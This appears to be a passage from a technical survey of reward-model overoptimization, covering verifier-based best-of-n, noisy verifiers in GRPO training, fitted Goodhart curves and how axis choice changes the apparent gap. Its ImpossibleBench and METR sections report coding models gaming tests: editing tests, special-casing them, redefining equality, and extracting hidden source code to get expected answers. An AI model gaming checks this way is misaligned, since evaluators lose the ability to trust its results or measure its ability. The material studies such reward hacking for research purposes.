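The last step is best-of-n with the verifier as the proxy. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the test problems rose until n = 400, or about 5.0 nats, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. The verifier's top score can't fall as n grows, so the drop in accuracy is overoptimization in the strict sense. The experiment has no gold model whose drift could explain the drop, and nobody had flipped any labels.

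Performance was high before it fell. At n = 100, which the researchers used for most of their tests, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer also helped. The best number of voters was three to five when there were 100 solutions and about 30 when there were 3,200. Voting helps if the solutions that fool the verifier give different answers.

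Checking the final answer is an imperfect way to judge whether a solution is sound. Some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and the labels count them as correct. In one example, the verifier gave such a solution a low score, which the researchers consider appropriate but the answer check counts as a mistake. When contractors re-solved a sample of the problems, they disagreed about the answers to 1.7% of them. Faulty problems affect the curve at every n, so they probably didn't create the peak.

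### Visible tests against hidden tests

A programming task can have many correct solutions, so correctness has to be measured with tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which both have extended versions with many more tests. A model wrote programs until one passed the original tests, which served as the proxy, and the extended tests then determined whether that program was correct. The researchers sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

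Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. More attempts can't fix this, because if only 70% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, its accuracy reaches only 70% even with unlimited attempts. That is still below the accuracy of a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first try.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost a set number of points, and a task with no passing program scored 0. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

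The share of wrong programs among those that pass the tests grows with the number of attempts because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more often wrong. In the table's invented example, half the tasks are easy, and each attempt at one has an 80% chance of producing a correct program and otherwise fails the tests. On the hard half, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a correct program and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that passes.

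| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct program | Tasks with a wrong program that passes | Average points if a wrong program costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 50% | 8% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 54% | 16% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

The share of tasks with a correct program never falls as the number of attempts grows. The last column peaks at two attempts only because a wrong program counts as worse than no program. The downturn that Stroebl and colleagues report therefore depends on a judgment about how harmful bugs are, whereas in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment accuracy itself falls.

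### Verifiers with a known error rate

When answers can be checked exactly, researchers can corrupt the proxy by a known amount and still measure the true objective. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP tasks with three tests each, and reversed some of the test results during training. They then evaluated the model on 90 other tasks, using the correct test results.

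In the main experiment, each group consisted of 16 responses to the same prompt, and with probability p the researchers reversed every test result in the group. The table gives the average score over two late checkpoints, where 1 means passing every test. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups reversed | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.8) |
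| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to 0.3) |

The model could learn from such poor data because the correctly rewarded groups outweigh the reversed ones. Suppose one of four responses is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. Reversing all four rewards flips the signs, giving −1.73 and 0.58. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel the signal from another 20%, leaving 60% of the signal in the right direction.

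Reversing results for individual responses did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 when the researchers reversed the results for whole responses and 0.854 when they reversed single tests, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. An individual error changes which response in a group looks best. Reversing a whole group also does this, but the effect averages out. The researchers did only two runs for each of the individual settings.

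The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The intervals are consistent with a loss of almost 3 points at 20%, and 90 problems is a small test set. The researchers also kept a penalty for responses without code and never reversed it, so even the noisiest runs received some reliable feedback about format.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) reversed the rewards for individual responses, with separate rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. They trained small models on GSM8K with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives percent accuracy, measured against the true answers, with and without a correction for the reversed rewards.

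| Wrong accepted / right rejected | Signal left | Qwen3-0.6B | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 100% | 74.3 | | 65.7 | |
| 5% / 15% | 80% | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 10% / 20% | 70% | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20% / 30% | 50% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30% / 40% | 30% | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40% / 50% | 10% | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

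A checker's errors shrink the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If it rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, a gap of 0.7. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 restores the averages to 1 and 0.

Since Dr.GRPO already subtracts the group's average, the correction only multiplies differences in reward by 1.43. Apart from step size, this is the same as cutting the KL penalty by 30%. So part of the accuracy lost to noise may come from weaker optimization under a fixed penalty. Plesner and colleagues used no KL penalty, which may be one reason their model tolerated errors better.

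The corrected Llama model beat its error-free counterpart by about 5 points at the lower error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but variation between runs could also contribute. The damage from errors depended on the model. On MATH, a harder set of problems, error rates of 30% and 40% cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9%, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 52.8% to 52.6%.

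They also measured the error rates of real reward models. One accepted 2% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 39% of right ones. A reward model for code accepted 53% of wrong programs. With these estimates, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models errors with the same two rates and also reports gains from correcting for them, with both artificial and real verifier errors.

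### Random errors and blind spots

In these experiments, the chance of a reward error depends only on whether the response is correct, which makes the errors relatively harmless. As long as the error rates for correct and wrong answers add up to less than 100%, correct answers get a higher average reward than wrong ones, so the policy with the highest noisy reward is also the most accurate.

Suppose two verifiers accept every correct answer and 10% of the initial policy's wrong ones. Verifier A accepts each wrong answer with a 10% chance. Verifier B accepts a wrong answer only if it opens with a particular phrase, as 10% of them initially do. Under A, a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.1 however the policy words it, but under B, a wrong answer with the phrase earns 1, as much as a correct one. On problems the policy can't solve, using the phrase is the only way to earn a reward from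 B, so B's rate of accepting wrong answers could rise from 10% towards 100% during training.

El Mansouri and colleagues cite evidence that language model judges accept wrong solutions because of phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step." Unit tests can also accept wrong solutions, and a wrong program that passes once will normally pass every time. The correction El Mansouri and colleagues use assumes fixed error rates, which they estimate partly from correct answers they altered, for example by changing numbers. If a policy learned to exploit such errors, those estimates would be out of date.

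Plesner and colleagues came closer to a reward with persistent blind spots when they replaced the test results with a language model's guesses about whether each test would pass. They had not built such blind spots into their artificial errors. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. The final score of 0.652 is lower than the average with 40% of groups reversed.

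The researchers call this consistent with overoptimization but don't claim to have found how the policy exploited the judge. They did only one run per judge, and the rising curve comes from training problems and the falling one from validation problems. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passing results, so the weaker judge's problem wasn't mainly a failure to reward good code.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

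A researcher can also design a task so that a program can pass the tests only by violating the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changed one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added a second that demanded a different result. Models were told to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any flawed test. Every program that passes therefore has a true score of zero, so the proxy score equals the gap between the proxy and the true objective.

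Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the researchers checked that both the original solution and an empty one failed the new tests. They removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two solutions passed. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because it has no standard solutions.

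GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or redefined what "equal" meant so that any comparison succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more often on SWE-bench, but newer Claude models cheated less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. As in other comparisons between finished models, the models also differ in training, so the differences in cheating may not come from capability alone.

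The rate counts only successful cheating. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails counts the same as one that doesn't try, so part of the trend may reflect skill at cheating rather than willingness to cheat.

The rates also depended heavily on the set-up:

- With a prompt that told it to pass all the tests without modifying them, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strict prompt brought this down to 1%, without a significant change in performance on the ordinary tasks.
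- An option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Making them read-only preserved performance but still allowed special cases.

### How scoring decided one result

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into the same behavior when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited the tests instead of doing the work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

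| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

Estimates from the same runs differ by a factor of more than 20. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can understate ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

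### What hidden tests miss

Hidden tests are more thorough than visible ones, but they cover only a finite sample of inputs. Stroebl and colleagues assume that a program that passes the hidden tests is correct, and argue that if this assumption is wrong, the true gaps are larger than the ones they found. That holds for bugs that the hidden tests miss. But they also describe tasks with ambiguous instructions, in which a program fails because it reports an error when given an empty list instead of returning an empty list. If the program's behavior is defensible, the hidden tests overstate the gap.

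Checkers that rely on exact answers can also reject correct work. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a text-matching checker that rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the reference answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Proof checkers come closest to an exact measure of correctness because they accept only valid proofs, but few tasks have a formal statement to prove.

Even for code, correctness is only part of quality. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the original tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and length less well than correct programs did. Essays and advice have no hidden test, and a proxy that scores them can go wrong by rewarding length or flattery, which numerical answers leave little room for. The point where accuracy on GSM8K began to fall, n = 400, is therefore a poor guide to where a chatbot's answers would start to get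 worse.

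## How the choice of axis and curve changes the apparent growth of the gap

The same proxy-gold gap can level off when plotted against the number of samples but grow at a steady rate when plotted against the square root of KL. The fitted curve matters too, because some formulas have a peak even when gold reward never falls in the data.

### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues used one formula for gold reward under best-of-n and another under reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the formulas are

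best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·ln d)

R is how far the average gold reward has risen above the initial policy's, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. A larger a means a steeper early rise, and a larger b means an earlier and sharper fall.

Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/2b, with height a²/4b. One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but a/2b is the value of d at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b·exp(a/b − 1). The table gives the peak positions and heights for invented constants.

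| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at which gold reward is back to its starting value | 25 nats | 148 nats |

Whatever the constants, gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the KL of its peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. A fall below the starting value is therefore almost impossible to observe with best-of-n. If gold reward peaks at n = 1,000, it returns to its starting value at 23.6 nats, which takes about 50 billion samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, √KL grows roughly in proportion to training steps, so gold reward would return to its starting value after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to peak.

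The position of the peak under reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, but raises its height only from 1.79 to 3.09. Two experiments with fairly similar proxies could therefore give very different estimates of how much KL is safe.

Retraining the proxy during a run also moves the peak. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds that each cover an equal share of d, and assume that a and b stay the same in every round. The final gold reward is then d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k), which peaks at k² times the KL at which a single-round run peaks. With four rounds, the 20 nats in the example become 321. They had not tested the assumption, and expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

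The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which has a finite slope there, but it extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third constant. The best fits had very small exponents, which make the curve almost the same as the logarithmic one.

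### Testing a formula beyond its data

A formula with a built-in peak can predict a fall that never happens. Suppose, in an example that isn't from the paper, that the proxy is perfect and gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score under best-of-n then rises steadily from 0.5 towards 1 as n grows. At n = 4, 16, 64 and 1,000, the gains are 0.300, 0.441, 0.485 and 0.499. The best-of-n formula fits these four points closely, with a ≈ 0.46 and b ≈ 0.11. But it peaks at about n = 300 and predicts a gain of only 0.4 at n = 60,000, where the real gain is 0.5.

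Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula passed a test that would expose such a mistake. They used it to predict results in advance, extrapolating from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, as described in the KL section. Their test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each run and compared it with the rest, but they don't claim to have chosen the formula before seeing the high-KL data.

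Both best-of-n constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* worked for every proxy size and only *b* changed. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size. The trends with the amount of training data were less regular.

When Gao and colleagues fitted the same formulas to proxy reward, they got much smaller values of b, and the fitted curves underestimated proxy reward at higher KL. A gap extrapolated from these fits would therefore be too small where optimization is strongest, even if the gold curve were exactly right.

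Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using the four kinds of Goodhart's law. They link a to the regressional kind, since ordinary noise in the proxy makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward. They attribute b mostly to the extremal kind, in which optimization leads the policy to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, b is smaller for larger reward models because they are more robust. This interpretation calls for caution, because b is also positive in the example of the perfect proxy, which makes no errors. A limit on how good a response can be also bends the curve.

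### One gap on four axes

The noise-only case from the first section shows how much the axis matters. If gold reward and noise both have a variance of 1, gold reward rises by exactly half as much as proxy reward, so it never falls and the gap equals the gain in gold reward. The table gives the results for best-of-n, which are calculated, not experimental.

| n | KL (nats) | √KL | Gain in proxy reward | Gap |
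|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The next table gives the average growth of the gap per unit of each scale.

| Range of n | Per extra sample | Per nat | Per unit of √KL | Per unit of proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 16 | 0.043 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
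| 16 to 64 | 0.009 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 64 to 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Plotted against n, the gap seems to stop growing almost at once. The curve still flattens on a logarithmic axis for n, because successive fourfold increases in n add 0.73, 0.52 and 0.41 to the gap. Against KL, the gap keeps growing but slows down. Against √KL it is nearly a straight line that steepens very slightly, and against proxy reward it is exactly straight.

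Fitting the best-of-n formula to these gold rewards gives a value of about 0.9 for a and almost zero for b. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' interpretation of b, since this proxy's only flaw is noise.

The choice of axis can also reverse the conclusion when gold reward does fall. Suppose the best-of-n formula has a = 1 and b = 0.2 and, for simplicity, that proxy reward is 1.5 times d.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward | Gap | Growth of the gap per unit of √KL | Growth of the gap per nat |
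|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.27 |

The gap between proxy and gold reward grows at an increasing rate when plotted against √KL and at a decreasing rate when plotted against KL, even while gold reward is falling. The reinforcement learning formula shows the same pattern as long as the gap is positive. A claim that the gap is growing faster and faster or levelling off therefore means little unless the writer names the axis.

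Stretching or compressing the axis doesn't change the order of the checkpoints, so on every scale that increases throughout the run, gold reward peaks at the same checkpoint and falls by the same amount, if it falls at all. Using proxy reward as the axis also makes it possible to locate the peak from the slope of the gap curve. The slope is one at the peak, because the gap grows by less than one unit per unit of proxy reward while gold reward is rising and by more than one while it is falling.

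### Strength as a weight

Some researchers define optimization strength by a setting of the optimizer rather than by how far the policy moves. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that maximizes its average proxy reward, multiplied by λ, minus its KL divergence from a starting distribution. That distribution is uniform over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. They call λ the optimization pressure, and it is the inverse of the KL penalty coefficient β in reinforcement learning.

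Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also measure optimization using a weight. They reward the policy for randomness with a coefficient α and define optimization pressure as e^(−α), which runs from 0, where the policy acts completely at random, to 1, where it is optimal for the proxy.

In the noise-only example, exponential tilting with weight λ gives a KL of λ² and a gap of λ, so the gap plotted against Marklund and colleagues' scale is a straight line. If α is 1/λ, the same gap is 1.4 at a pressure of 0.5 on the bounded scale, 9.5 at 0.9 and 99.5 at 0.99. This curve looks almost flat for most of its length and then appears to rise sharply. In a real environment with limited rewards, the gap would eventually stop growing, but much of the change would still occur near the end of the bounded scale.

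Karwowski and colleagues used small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they could calculate the best policy for a given reward. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a randomly drawn reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations.

Their main measure is the height of the drop, meaning the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. This doesn't depend on the scale of the horizontal axis. They also tried measures that do, such as the areas under the curve on either side of the peak and the slopes of lines fitted to each side. All the measures were highly correlated, which is reassuring, but they all used the same bounded scale.

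"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains the drop geometrically. A policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a shape with flat faces. At first, improving the proxy moves the point straight through the interior, which also improves the true reward if the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A drop can therefore start abruptly, whereas the curves in Gao and colleagues' formulas bend smoothly.

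Marklund and colleagues add a scale for the quality of the proxy, the number of bits of information it contains about the true reward. They prove that an agent which fully optimizes the proxy can stay above a safety threshold only if the proxy contains at least

(1 / attainability) × (a factor that grows with the threshold)

bits. Attainability is the largest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Suppose this chance is one in a million and the threshold is 0.5. If the baseline for optimizing an unrelated objective is 0.01, the second factor is about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

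The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about another's. Real reward models, however, generalize between similar responses. An extension lets groups of outcomes share a reward, but the groups must still be independent, so the number of bits is only a rough guide for language models.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that weak optimization can help. However few bits are available, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, as long as the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. Together the two results suggest that true value rises and then falls as λ increases, but they don't determine the λ at which it peaks.

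### How the amount of data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no formula for how gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue that the attainable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√( min( ln M, K ) )

The mathematical model has many possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses the pairs to compare without knowing the prompt or the rewards.

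The KL budget limits the gain to s√(2K), as in the KL section. The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the best that a policy can do is find the best suitable response among those. On average at most 2pM are suitable, and the expected gain from the best of them is no more than

s · √( 2 · ln(1 + 2pM) )

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives a full ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked suitable response, or the best of a random subset if the KL budget is small. With M = 300,000 and p = 1, the data limit is 5.2 standard deviations. The construction can rank 774 responses, the best of which is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. As the budget and the amount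 of data grow, the limit is at most √2 times what the construction achieves.

Under this law, doubling the number of comparisons, M, raises the useful KL budget by only 0.69 nats. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the gain by 10% from its value at 300,000 comparisons would take about 4.2 million comparisons.

The theorem limits how high gold reward can rise but doesn't predict a decline. Its proxy is ideal because it scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average gold reward, so there is no gap, and a larger KL budget can't make the best policy worse. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimization, but in their model the extra budget neither helps nor hurts. Gold reward can decline only if the proxy has worse errors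 than the ideal one.

They tested the law by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward under best-of-n or exponential tilting. They then fitted four curves to the peaks from ten amounts of data. The table shows R², the share of variation each curve explains, for four of their ten settings.

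| Proxy size (parameters), labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The R² for √(ln M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten settings. The experiment is good evidence that peak gold reward grows much more slowly than √M, but weaker evidence that it grows as √(ln M) in particular. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, the test found no significant difference between √(ln M) and ln M, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. With the larger proxies trained on clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better at the 5% level.

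The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, it deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise. Extending the data to a trillion comparisons would only double that deviation.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The gains may therefore come partly from the greater variety of prompts, not only from the larger number of comparisons.

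The largest n that Aouad and colleagues used, 8,192, allows a KL of only 8.0 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the data are still the tighter limit in the model only if p is below about 0.5%, and the fitted curves don't include p. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values rather than normally distributed. They also didn't test the law on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

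### Normalization

The size of a gap depends on how a researcher scales the rewards. In the noise-only example, rescaling the proxy can remove the gap, as the section on gold reward models showed.

Experiments also measure the drop in different units. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. measure gold reward in standard deviations of gold scores, while Karwowski et al. set the worst possible policy at 0 and the best at 1. A drop of 0.3 is therefore modest on the standard-deviation scale but almost a third of the possible range on the 0-to-1 scale.

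Scaling each prompt's gold scores separately can move the peak, while multiplying every score by the same number can't. Suppose half of the prompts follow the best-of-n formula with a = 2 and b = 1, and the other half with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The average gold reward peaks at 1.3 nats. Suppose also that the first group's scores have four times the standard deviation of the second group's. Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation then gives the first group less weight and moves the peak to 2.0 nats. Aouad and colleagues avoid this by dividing all gains by one fixed standard deviation.

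Replacing average gold reward with a win rate can reverse the direction of the curve, because a few very bad answers can dominate an average but each can lose only one comparison. Suppose all responses start with a gold reward of 0, and optimization raises 98% of them to 0.2 but lowers the other 2% to −20. The average gold reward falls to about −0.2. If the probability of winning a comparison is the logistic function of the difference in gold reward, the win rate against the initial policy rises from 50% to about 54%.

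### Where an experiment stops

If gold reward is still rising when an experiment ends, the highest measured point is the last one. Under the best-of-n formula, if the true peak is at 16 nats and the experiment stops at 8.0, the measured peak would have half the true KL but 91% of the true height, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. The range of an experiment therefore affects the measured height of a peak much less than its measured position, which favors analyses that use only the height, such as Aouad and colleagues'.

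Because the curve is flat near its top, the measured position of the peak is also sensitive to noise. At a KL 20% away from the peak, gold reward is only about 1% lower, a difference too small to detect with a modest number of prompts. Taking the highest of several noisy points as the peak also tends to overstate its height slightly.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need the true reward. A developer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance between successive policies drops below a threshold that depends on this angle. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in their experiments, but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop before any reward function within the angle could fall,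 even if the true reward would have kept rising.

### Which gold model scores the curve

A gold model that shares the proxy's biases can make quality appear to peak later than it does. Suppose true quality follows the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.2, so it peaks at 6.25 nats with a height of 1.25. If the gold model overrates the same long answers as the proxy, it might add 0.3·d to the score. The measured curve then has a = 1.3 and peaks at 10.6 nats with a height of 2.1. A developer who trained to the measured peak would go 4.3 nats past the true one.

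A gold model that underrates unfamiliar answers has the opposite effect. If it subtracts 0.05·d² from the same true quality, the measured curve peaks at 4 nats, and a developer would stop optimizing too early. Neither error changes the curve's general shape, so a good fit to the formula is not evidence that the gold model is right. Scoring the same responses with a second gold model takes little extra computation, and if the curve peaks at a different point, at least one model gives the wrong peak.
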